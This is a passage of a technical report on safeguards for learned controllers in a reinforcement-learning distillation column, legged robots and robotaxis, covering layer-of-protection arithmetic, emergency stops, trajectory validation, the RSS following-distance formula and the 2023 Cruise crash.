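where L is the number of actions and V is the largest possible return. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, V is 10. Even if η is so large that the logarithm term vanishes, the bound after 30 rounds is about 230, while no two returns can differ by more than 20. The theorem starts to say something useful only after about 360 rounds. Even then, a policy with nearly the best possible return may be unsafe if the reward leaves out a hazard. The same limitation applies to Zhu, Takami and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, whose method ensures that the policy steadily improves.

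An experiment with water tanks shows how much can depend on details the theory doesn't cover. In *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020) tested the algorithm without its factorial part on three real tanks, each draining into the next. To keep the lowest tank 30% full, the policy could move the inlet valve by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 percentage points every two seconds. The reward was 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|), which is highest at the target. Training took 30 trials and about four hours.

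When the policy received one set of sensor readings per step, it failed to hold the level, which averaged 26.6% with a spread of about 12 points over ten repetitions. With four sets of readings per step, the level settled in 82 seconds, compared with 208 seconds under a PID controller, and averaged 31.4% with a spread of 1.5 points. Both versions used the same reward and penalty on policy changes.

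Yokogawa's commercial version also handles limits partly through the reward. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Karthik Gopalakrishnan of Yokogawa describes boundaries on the control parameters and a "punishment" that grows as the process moves away from the desired outcome. This discourages violations but does not rule them out. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) still lists hard constraints as a major challenge for process control.

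### Layers of protection

Process engineers assume that any controller will sometimes fail, and estimate how often an accident would follow. In a layer of protection analysis, they multiply the yearly frequency of an upset (a disturbance that would cause an accident if nothing stopped it) by each safeguard's probability of failing when needed.

Suppose a column's controller causes a dangerous rise in pressure once in ten years. An alarm sounds, and the operator fails to correct the problem one time in ten. An interlock should then shut off the heat, but fails one time in a hundred. Finally, a mechanical relief valve should release the pressure to a safe place, and it too fails one time in a hundred. The accident frequency is

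0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 a year

or one accident per million years. These are illustrative figures, not ENEOS's. The table shows how the result changes with a worse controller or a shared sensor.

| Case | Upsets a year | Alarm and operator fail | Interlock fails | Relief valve fails | One accident in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 years |
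| Controller causes ten times as many upsets | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100,000 years |
| Faulty sensor shared with interlock | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 years |
| Faulty sensor shared with interlock and alarm | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 10,000 years |

A controller that causes ten times as many upsets makes accidents ten times as frequent. The plant can compensate with an interlock that fails one time in a thousand, without changing the policy. But HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies a probability of failure per demand only to protection that has to act no more than once a year. With ten upsets a year, and operators catching nine of them, the interlock would reach that limit. Beyond it, engineers have to rate the interlock by its failures per hour, and they can no longer calculate the accident rate by simply multiplying the upset rate by the chances that the operators and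 the interlock fail.

The last two rows assume that a tenth of the original upsets, or one every hundred years, start with a pressure sensor that reads too low. The learned controller then adds heat. If the interlock uses the same sensor, it gets a normal reading and does nothing, so its probability of failure is 1. If the alarm uses that sensor too, only the relief valve is left. The other upsets add slightly less than one accident per million years in either case.

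The shared sensor is therefore as harmful as the tenfold increase in upsets, and ten times worse if it also feeds the alarm. Even a perfect policy would not help, because adding heat is the right response to the reading it receives. Separate sensors can also fail together, for instance if the same deposit blocks both their connections to the column.

### What IEC 61511 lets a controller claim

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, limits the figures that engineers may use in such a calculation. It distinguishes the basic process control system, which keeps the plant running normally, from safety instrumented systems such as interlocks, which must meet much stricter design and testing rules. A learned controller that does not meet those rules counts as basic control. Slides from the UK's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) include operator actions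 in the basic control system, so the people whom the learned controller replaced at Yokkaichi also counted as basic control.

The first limit concerns the controller as a cause of accidents. Engineers may not assume that a basic control system fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours. That is 0.088 times a year, which most companies round to 0.1. Ed Marszal, who heads the consultancy Kenexis and sits on a committee that develops the standard, considers this pessimistic for hardware faults but defends it because companies often change control loops without formal review. To claim a lower rate, a company must design, test and maintain the loop as a safety-critical controller.

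The second limit is on how far engineers may count the controller as a safeguard. In the first edition, IEC (2003) required the risk reduction claimed for a basic control system to be below a factor of 10, and the current edition allows up to and including 10. Kenexis explains that engineers should claim no risk reduction for a loop in a scenario where its failure caused the upset. If the control system is the cause, they may count at most one further safeguard that runs through it.

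This rule affects the limits on a learned controller's commands. Suppose those limits and the operator's alarm both run in the plant's main control system. In a scenario that starts with a failure of that system, analysts can credit either the alarm or the limits, but not both. The limits may therefore not lower the calculated accident frequency, even if they prevent many upsets in practice.

Proving that the Yokkaichi policy never sends a dangerous command while its sensors are accurate would also change little. The analysis would still start from 0.1 upsets a year, because sensors, valves and computers can fail too and the loop as a whole does not meet the stricter rules. The interlock and relief valve would therefore need to be just as reliable. The proof might still pay for itself by preventing shutdowns and spoiled product, and it would matter more in a plant that had no room for another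 independent safeguard.

However, 0.1 is a minimum, and a learned controller does not automatically qualify for it. HSE expects operating experience in a similar application, reliability analysis or industry data to support the claimed failure rate. In guidance written well before the ENEOS project, HSE calls direct process control by a learning system "novel" and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks.

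ENEOS's operating record alone cannot justify the figure. If dangerous upsets occurred at random, on average 0.75 times a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in four years, so four years without one rule out only higher rates with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1 a year would take 30 years without an upset. But with the other safeguards from the example, even 0.75 upsets a year would mean only one accident in about 130,000 years. The independent safeguards make it reasonable to run the controller while its record is still short.

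Yokogawa's Hiroshi Tanoguchi gives a similar account in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry*. The company reassured operators by keeping the existing interlocks, and checked the model against the Japanese government's guidelines on the reliability of AI in plants. Two of the people who set up the project, one from each company, had served on the committee that wrote those guidelines.

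### Other plants

Few other plants have reported this kind of direct control. Gopalakrishnan describes a trial at the Saudi oil company Aramco in which several learned agents controlled a facility together. A layer of protection analysis should not count such agents as backups for each other if they use the same sensors, software or training simulator, because one fault could make them all act wrongly.

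Another trial, at a Japanese brewery, cut a craft beer's fermentation time from 336 hours to 240. Gopalakrishnan expects a typical project to take one to two years, and says that much of the industry accepted AI as an adviser before letting it control anything.

### Operators who no longer turn the valves

The safety argument for the Yokkaichi column relies on operators to respond to alarms and to take over if someone switches off the learned controller. Both roles depend on attention and skill, which may fade if the controller works well for years.

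During the 35-day run, operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the controller, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The run ended without a manual takeover. The calls show that the operators were paying attention, but that some wanted permission before using the override. In a fast-developing upset, a phone call could use up the time available. Operators need clear authority to switch off the controller before explaining why.

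Since then the operators have become comfortable with the controller, and staff interviewed by Yokogawa put its reliability at "100%". Tanoguchi says that after the change the operator "did not need to do anything". This relieved operators of tedious work, and Yokogawa argues that it also prevents human error. But it also makes a rare mistake by the controller harder to notice, because operators who have learned that strange valve movements usually turn out well have less reason to question the next one.

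HSE gives one in ten as the typical chance that an operator in a well-designed system fails to respond correctly. If inattention raised that to one in two, the accident frequency in the original example would rise fivefold, to once in 200,000 years. Inattention would not affect the interlock or relief valve.

Operators' loss of skill is harder to guard against. Staff at Yokkaichi say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation if something goes wrong. In normal operation, an experienced person made about 35,000 rounds of adjustments a year to these two valves. An operator who joined after 2022 may never have done this for a full shift, and the company has said that experienced staff are retiring. The data centres could fall back on conventional software, so their fallback did not depend on operators staying in practice.

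Staff say they have learned new techniques by watching the policy, but watching doesn't give them practice at running the column themselves. The plant could schedule regular shifts under manual control, which would use some extra steam, or let operators practise on the simulator used to train the policy. If nobody can still balance the column by hand, operators can only fall back on shutting it down.

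## Stopping a machine that can fall over: legged robots

Operators can shut down a distillation column that they cannot balance by hand, but cutting power to a walking robot's motors may make it fall. Most interlocks and emergency stops work by removing power, so they create a hazard on legged robots.

A legged robot's learned policy also works on a shorter timescale than one in a cooling plant or a chemical column. It helps decide where the feet go and how the robot keeps its balance, and a mistake can make the robot fall in about a second, before a supervisor can do anything useful.

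### Which robots walk under learned policies

Boston Dynamics makes Spot, a four-legged robot that inspects factories, mines and nuclear sites. Its walking software used to run dozens of model-predictive controllers at once, each planning the next steps differently, and follow the plan with the best score. Spot fell only once every few hundred hours, but any change to the scoring risked making Spot walk worse in other situations. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes the replacement, which reached customers in 2024. A policy trained by reinforcement learning now handles the part of the stepping strategy that engineers found hard to program, and a model-based controller does the rest.

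Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged robot that moves bins in warehouses and factories. Its *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes an RL policy that moves Digit's legs, torso and arms together, using a network with fewer than a million parameters. At a conference, the company showed Digit using an early version to pick up groceries, but it doesn't say whether the Digits at customers' sites use the policy.

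Researchers have also run simulation-trained policies on ANYbotics' ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot, and on two robots from the Chinese maker Unitree, the four-legged Go2 and the humanoid H1. Those experiments show what the hardware can do, but the policies may differ from the controllers the makers install. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025), for example, reports a research policy that ran at over 5.2 metres a second, more than three times the top speed of Spot's default controller. A factory owner can learn little about Spot as sold from tests of that policy.

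### Training on randomised physics

Practising on real stairs can damage both the robot and the stairs, according to NVIDIA, so the controller learns by trial and error in a physics simulator. Boston Dynamics ran more than a million simulations, each with randomly chosen stair dimensions, terrain roughness and ground friction. It rewarded the controller for following navigation commands without falling or bumping into things. Agility simulates decades of practice in three or four days, then runs the finished network on the robot with no further training.

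Randomizing the simulated physics keeps the policy from relying on one version of it. Suppose every simulated floor had a friction coefficient of 0.8, which lets a foot push sideways with up to 80% of the weight on it. The policy might learn to push with 70% of that weight, and would then slip on a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.4. If friction varies from 0.3 to 1 during training, the policy gets more reward by stepping in ways that work across most of that range. Agility's network also has a memory of recent moments, so it can in principle adjust after a foot slides.

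But Boston Dynamics describes the result as a policy that works better on average across the simulated environments. A policy can do well on average and still fall every time it meets a rare icy floor. Widening the range of simulated conditions doesn't fix this problem, and can make the robot needlessly cautious on ordinary floors.

A more accurate simulator reduces the uncertainty that randomisation has to cover. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* compares measurements from the real robot with simulated ones, using statistics such as the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift that turns one set of values into the other. If simulated knee torques were 10, 12 and 14 newton metres and the real ones 11, 13 and 15, the distance would be 1. A search program then adjusts simulator settings that are hard to measure directly to reduce this distance.

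### Testing before release

Boston Dynamics tests each new policy in simulated scenarios of increasing difficulty, for instance by lowering the friction to find the slipperiest floor the robot can cross. It also checks that the policy performs well in hundreds of scenarios that the existing controller handles well. The policy then runs on an internal fleet of robots that walk day and night on stairs and different floors, and in simulated weather, for a combined total of more than 2,000 hours a week.

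That is enough to measure how often the robots fall. If the old controller fell once every 500 hours, five weeks of testing would produce about 20 falls. A policy that fell half as often would produce about 10, and the old controller would have only about a 1% chance of falling 10 or fewer times. Injuries are much rarer than falls, so five weeks is too short to measure how often a fall would hurt someone. The 250,000 km that Spots had walked by the time of the announcement don't show this either, since most of that distance must have come from the older controller.

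When a robot in the fleet falls, engineers try to recreate the fall in simulation and add it to the training or evaluation scenarios. They can't add a fall that the simulator cannot reproduce, perhaps because a loose cable caught a foot. Once a scenario has been used for training, passing it is weaker evidence that the policy will cope with something new.

### What happens when the power goes off

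A two-legged robot with locked joints behaves roughly like an inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a rod that pivots at the floor. For small angles, the lean θ obeys

d²θ/dt² = (g/l)θ

where g is gravity and l is the height of the centre of mass. If the robot starts at rest with a lean of θ₀, the solution is θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(ωt), with ω = √(g/l). For a centre of mass 0.9 m high, ω is 3.3 per second. A lean of 2° reaches 30° when cosh(ωt) = 15, which takes 1.03 seconds.

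A robot with working motors can catch itself by stepping. In the same model, the robot comes to rest over its new foothold if the foot lands x + v/ω from the old one, where x is how far the centre of mass has moved past the old foothold and v is the speed of the centre of mass. For this fall, the required step length is 3 cm at the start and doubles every 0.21 seconds.

| Time | Lean | Step needed |
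|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2° | 3 cm |
| 0.2 s | 2.5° | 6 cm |
| 0.5 s | 5.4° | 16 cm |
| 0.75 s | 12° | 37 cm |
| 1 s | 27° | 85 cm |

Half a second into the fall, an ordinary step is still enough to catch the robot. After a second, the step would have to be almost as long as the height of the robot's centre of mass, and the foot would have to land instantly. Without power the robot can't step, and its joints may go limp, so that it crumples as it topples. The latest Digit weighs 129 kg, according to 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). If its centre of mass dropped 0.9 m, it would release about 1,100 joules and could hit the floor, or a person, at 15 km an hour.

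A four-legged robot is easier to stop safely. When it stands still, its weight rests inside the rectangle formed by its feet, and it can bend its legs until its body touches the floor. Suppose the left and right feet are 40 cm apart and the centre of mass is 50 cm up. The robot would tip sideways only on a slope steeper than about 22°. Lowering the centre of mass to 20 cm would raise that limit to 45°. In a trot, however, only two feet touch the ground at a time, so the robot needs power to put the other two down before it can sit.

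### Emergency stops and controlled descent

A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, while a category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm® Safety and Operations Manual* (2025) specifies category 0 for the safety-related stop of a Spot with an arm. The arm collapses at once, because a stiff arm could flail or prop the falling robot in an unstable position. On flat ground the body also sinks, but on a slope or stairs the robot may tip over. The stop can take 200 milliseconds to respond, and operators should assume the robot needs 1.2 m of space in front and behind and 2 m to each side.

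Spot also has a gentler software stop. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes a setting that makes the robot try to halt and sit before the motors lose power. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* recommends this setting because cutting power abruptly makes the robot drop. But sitting down under control requires working motors and balance software, and a fault in either may be the reason for the stop.

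The same service can cut power when the robot loses contact with its operator. A device away from the robot must keep answering a changing numerical challenge, and the service cuts motor power if the answers stop for longer than a set time. At 1 metre a second, a two-second timeout lets the robot walk another 2 m, while a much shorter one could stop it at every brief radio dropout. The software accepts timeouts of up to 65,530 seconds (about 18 hours), long enough to make the check useless. Since version 3.3, users can also run Spot without the service. Anyone assessing safety at a site therefore has to check how its operators configured the robot.

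A protective device can itself cause a legged robot to fall. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* recounts that Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, and Digit fell when communication with that controller failed. Later versions carry a safety PLC, a dedicated industrial computer that can intervene if the main software makes a bad decision. They also have a category 1 stop for lost connections.

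Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports performance level d for these safety functions, meaning each should fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. All Digit robots combined have run for about 65,000 hours, far too few to confirm such a rate, so the claim has to be based on the circuit's design and reliability data for its parts. The rating covers only the safety functions, not how often Digit falls.

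Agility doesn't say which software keeps Digit balanced during a category 1 stop. If the learned policy does, the stop protects people when Digit walks to the wrong place, but not when the policy fails to keep the robot balanced, because the stop would then depend on the part that failed. An interlock that shares a sensor with the controller has the same weakness. A Simplex-style backup would need its own way to bring a robot to rest from mid-stride, which is a hard walking problem.

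### Why tight limits don't suit legs

Data-centre operators could limit how much each command changed in one step. A similar limit on leg speed could make a legged robot fall, because it has to step quickly to recover its balance. Boston Dynamics' *Safe Handling for Spot* warns that a powered robot may flail its legs to keep its balance if someone lifts it.

Spot's arm is easier to limit. Software caps the torque at every joint. Every joint except the gripper also has a mechanical clutch that slips if the load gets too high, which limits the force even if the software fails. Under direct control, an operator can command the gripper to move at up to 0.75 metres a second, but its actual speed can briefly exceed the commanded speed when the body lurches to stay upright or the robot falls. Software also limits forces on the arm that could unbalance the robot, but Boston Dynamics states in its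 manual that this is not a safety function.

### Keeping people out of reach

Because a stop can end in a fall, makers also rely on keeping people away from the robot. Boston Dynamics restricts the arm-equipped Spot to industrial or controlled places, with trained operators and only occasional bystanders. Its obstacle avoidance covers the body and legs but won't stop the arm from hitting something. Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide*, an older document, tells people to keep 2 m away and never to stand below the robot on stairs. Some newer features that look protective were designed for other purposes. On security patrols, according to The Robot Report, Spot pauses when it detects a person to take pictures and raise an alert, and then carries on.

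Agility went further and put every Digit in the field behind physical barriers, because it judged that the onboard PLC, the category 1 stop and a control pendant for staff were not enough to keep people safe. The safety argument therefore depended on the barriers. Digit's 65,000 operating hours behind them are evidence of how well it moves bins, but provide very little evidence of how it behaves around people.

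In September 2026 Agility announced Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes sensors and AI algorithms that detect people nearby and make the robot stop or sit down. 智东西 adds that a separate safety controller triggers the protective response, and that early access should begin in the first half of 2027. Without barriers, the safety case must also cover detection, because even a reliable stop can't protect someone the algorithms miss.

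The robot also has to detect people from several metres away. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second while the robot approaches at 1 metre a second. If the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and 1.5 seconds to slow down and sit, the gap closes by almost 4 metres. Adding 1.8 metres in case the robot topples forward at full length brings the distance to nearly 6 metres. In a busy aisle, this robot would spend much of its time sitting down.

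### Standards still in draft

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2024) lists the revision of its first part at final ballot in October 2024, and that revision became the 2025 edition. Conventional industrial robots stand on a fixed base and don't fall over when they stop. Novanta, a company helping to write the new rules, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that no earlier standard covers humanoids that balance actively.

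The new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), applies to machines that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including four-legged ones. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which suggests publication around mid-2028. In 2026 the text was a committee draft, and a second part, on integrating such robots into a workplace, was still to come.

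The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, and hazards from nuclear environments and explosive atmospheres. Spot already works in nuclear decommissioning, so the draft won't cover every existing use even once it is published.

China is moving on a similar schedule. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft plan to write those standards by 2028. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory standards, including ones for electrical and mechanical safety.

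Companies disagree about how much to do in the meantime. Agility Robotics argues that firms whose demonstration robots bump into or strike people have not prioritised safety. Agility sells a competing product and gives no figures for injuries or near misses in its own account. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside cages within 18 months, before the standards are ready. Koetsier also notes that a polished demonstration doesn't show how a robot will behave in the rare situations that determine whether it is safe.

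### No proof for the walking policy

Neither Boston Dynamics nor Agility cites a formal guarantee for its walking policy. Agility calls its policy an "always on" safety layer, but its evidence is training and demonstrations.

Proving that a legged robot will never fall would be difficult. Spot has three motors in each leg, so a basic model needs 12 joint angles, six numbers for the body's position and orientation, and a speed for each, which makes 36 state variables. The tests by Yun and colleagues used at most ten. The proof would also need a model of the dynamics, which change whenever a foot lands or lifts and depend on the friction of a floor the robot has not yet touched. A guarantee that assumed a friction coefficient of at least 0.5 would not apply on a patch of oil. Proving that the robot never falls would also not rule out its walking into someone.

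A narrower proof looks more feasible. Engineers might show that a simple controller can always lower a four-legged robot to the ground when it is standing still on a flat, dry floor. But an ordinary power cut also does the least harm in that situation, and the proof would not cover a robot halfway up a staircase.

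## Checking trajectories and falling back to a safe state in robotaxis

A car stays upright when it stops, so stopping is a more promising fallback for a robotaxi than for a two-legged robot. But a stop that is harmless at the kerb can block a fire engine at a junction, and in 2023 a robotaxi worsened a pedestrian's injuries by trying to pull over. With no driver on board, the car's software has to reject unsafe manoeuvres and, when it can't continue a trip, choose where and how to stop.

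### From sensors to steering

Engineers have usually built driving software as a chain of stages. Waymo (2020), a robotaxi company, describes three of them. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser-based distance sensor) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go. The planner then picks a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. If perception detects road works in the next lane and prediction indicates that a cyclist there will move over, the planner can slow the car early. A final stage, control, turns the trajectory into steering, braking and acceleration. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, regard control as well understood in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

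Separate stages make it easier to find which one failed, but each passes on only part of its information. For example, a planner might receive "cyclist, 12 km/h" but not the fact that the cyclist is looking over one shoulder. Waymo now trains the stages together. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes a large model in which one network combines the camera, lidar and radar data. Another, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes, such as a vehicle on fire next to a lane that is technically clear. A decoder uses both results to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories. The parts exchange embeddings, long lists of numbers that carry more detail than object labels. Because the full model is too big to run in a car, Waymo trains a smaller one to imitate it.

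Learning is therefore now used to choose trajectories as well as for perception. The model still outputs objects and road layouts alongside the embeddings, so other software can check whether a trajectory crosses a pedestrian's predicted path. A pure end-to-end network would give that software much less information for such checks.

### Waymo's validation layer

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company's cars run a separate validation layer that checks every trajectory the learned model proposes against hard physical constraints and traffic laws. The layer acts as a backstop if a trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision.

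Some of these checks could be simple arithmetic. A car that takes a bend of radius r at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r, and its tyres can supply at most μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity. At 15 metres a second on a 25 m bend, the car needs 9 m/s². On a dry road with μ = 0.8, the tyres can supply only 7.8 m/s², so a checker should reject the trajectory. At 12 metres a second the car needs 5.8 m/s², which the tyres can supply on the dry road but not on a wet one with μ = 0.4, so even this check depends on a good estimate of friction.

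Judging whether a path risks a collision is harder, because the answer depends on what other people will do. Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The monitor in a textbook Simplex architecture, by contrast, is small enough for engineers to prove its rules correct. A learned monitor may recognise dangers that no simple rule covers, but engineers have to test it to find out how often it is wrong, as they do with the learned driver.

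A monitor can also be too strict. Suppose it checks ten trajectories a second, or 36,000 an hour, and wrongly rejects one in a million. Each car would then brake or swerve needlessly about once every 28 hours, and a fleet of 3,000 cars on the road would together do so more than 100 times an hour. A looser threshold would prevent some of these false alarms but increase the number of dangerous trajectories the monitor accepts.

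Waymo describes the layer that checks trajectories as independent, but according to its December 2025 account, the decoder that generates trajectories also generates signals for validating them. If the layer relies on those signals, or on the list of objects used for planning, a pedestrian whom perception misses will be missing from both the plan and the check. The same problem arises in a chemical plant when a controller and its interlock share a pressure sensor. Waymo's 2020 report describes independent collision-avoidance systems that guard against such misses. They scan the road just ahead of and behind the car, and slow or stop it if the main system fails to react to an object. An assessor would need to know which sensors and software each safeguard shares with the main system before crediting it.

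### A following distance with a proof

Mobileye, by contrast, published its rules as formulas. In its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues try to express the legal duty to take reasonable care mathematically. The rules include not hitting the car in front, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor. They apply to any driving policy, learned or hand-written, because they restrict how the car moves, not how the software decides.

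In the model's worst case for two cars in one lane, the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate B. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may be accelerating at a rate a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b until it stops.

During the response time, the rear car travels v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. Stopping from that speed takes another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b). The front car travels v_f²/(2B) before it stops. Because the rear car brakes more gently, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. The safe distance is therefore the rear car's total travel minus the front car's:

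d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The rear car speeds up to 21 m/s and covers 10.25 m before it brakes. It then needs another 55.1 m to stop, for a total of 65.4 m. The front car stops in 25 m, so the rear car has to stay at least 40.4 m behind, which is about two seconds at 20 m/s. The table shows how the distance depends on the assumptions.

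| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 56.5 m |
| Rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

The proof that this distance prevents rear-end collisions works by induction. The gap was safe just before it became too short, so the rear car has just enough room to respond. If it brakes as required, the cars can't touch before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. A stopped car may not set off until the gap is safe, and then the same reasoning applies.

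*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rules, with separate safety theorems for cars driving in the same direction and cars driving towards each other. In the second case, both cars have to stop, so the safe distances are much longer. With the figures above and both cars braking at 4 m/s², they would need about 131 m between them.

In traffic, the software works out the highest acceleration the rules allow with respect to each nearby car, then keeps to the lowest of these limits. This is quick, and it works because the rules never require opposite actions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a rule telling a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front.

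The guarantee depends on what other drivers do. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the 8 assumed in the formula, the rear car in the example hits it at about 6 metres a second, even though it followed every rule. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would prevent this, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say the gaps required would be too large for traffic to flow normally. They want regulators to set the formula's values, because these determine what each driver may expect of the others. They also accept that a car hemmed in on all sides can't prevent every crash, and RSS guarantees only that a car that follows the rules won't cause one.

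The proof also assumes that the car detects other vehicles and measures their distances and speeds correctly. Mobileye proposes using at least two independent sensing systems to detect every object. If each made a dangerous error once in about 32,000 hours, and the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Engineers can test for one error in 32,000 hours much more easily than for one in a billion. But fog or low sun could affect both systems at once, and they would then fail together more often than calculated.

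An assessor can recompute Mobileye's 40.4 m following distance with a calculator and dispute the braking rates used. Waymo's layer checks more than following distance, but Waymo hasn't published its rules in a comparable form, so outsiders have to judge it mainly by how the cars behave.

### Stopping in lane or pulling over

When a robotaxi can't continue its trip, it tries to reach a stable stopped state called a minimal-risk condition. The driving that gets it there is called a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the definition requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk.

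Waymo's 2020 report lists three triggers for falling back to a safe state: a fault in the driving system, a collision, and a change in conditions, such as a snowstorm, that takes the car outside its operational design domain. The software runs thousands of checks a second to detect them. Its response depends on the type of road, the traffic and the severity of the fault.

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), used a five-level scale for faults. The scale appears in the investigation report that Cruise (2024) released after its most serious crash.

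| Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|
| Minor fault, full driving ability | Keep working until the end of the shift |
| Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
| Fault that threatens driving ability | Pull over at a safe place and park |
| Main driving system partly lost | Slow down gradually under the backup system while steering away from junctions and other risky places |
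| Main driving system completely lost | Stop quickly in the lane and park |

The worse the fault, the less choice the car has about where to stop. A car that brakes in its lane needs little more than working brakes, but it may block traffic or get hit from behind. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to find a space, check for cyclists and steer. It also takes longer, and the driving software has to keep working the whole time. From 12 metres a second, hard braking at 6 m/s² stops the car in 2 seconds and 12 m, while gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes 6 seconds and 36 m.

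Backup hardware makes it more likely that a robotaxi can reach a safe state. In 2020, Waymo's cars had backup power, steering and brakes, and a second computer that ran constantly and could bring the car to a safe stop. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a computer with two halves that normally share the work, either of which can take over if the other has a fault. This protects against a broken chip, but not against a network that interprets the scene incorrectly while the hardware is working.

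### Asking remote staff for advice

A robotaxi that can't choose an action with confidence can also request help from a person. This may let it continue the trip, but the request doesn't stop the car, which still needs something safe to do until the answer arrives.

Waymo's remote staff advise the car but do not steer it, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car. The onboard software makes the driving decisions, so steering does not rely on a radio link. At 15 metres a second, a car would travel 7.5 m during a half-second delay before a remote command took effect.

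Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. They can't watch every car continuously at that ratio, so each car has to recognise when it needs help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) questioned companies about their remote staff and found that safety practices varied across the industry.

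### How pulling over injured a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She had crossed the robotaxi's lane when oncoming traffic forced her to stop in front of the Nissan. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the events that followed for the report that Cruise released.

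| Time from robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, when the robotaxi is about 6.5 m from the point of impact |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h, then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
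| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 s | The robotaxi comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The fallback ran as designed, but the car had misinterpreted the scene.

After a collision, the software chose between an emergency stop and a less drastic stop in the outermost lane, partly according to where the impact had occurred. It judged this from tracking data recorded just before the collision. The car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar, leaving only a raised leg in view. The software wrongly concluded that she had been beside the car, so it chose the lane stop instead of the emergency stop that a correct judgement would have triggered. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map made the software treat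 the position as unacceptable. With a correct map, the car would probably not have needed to move.

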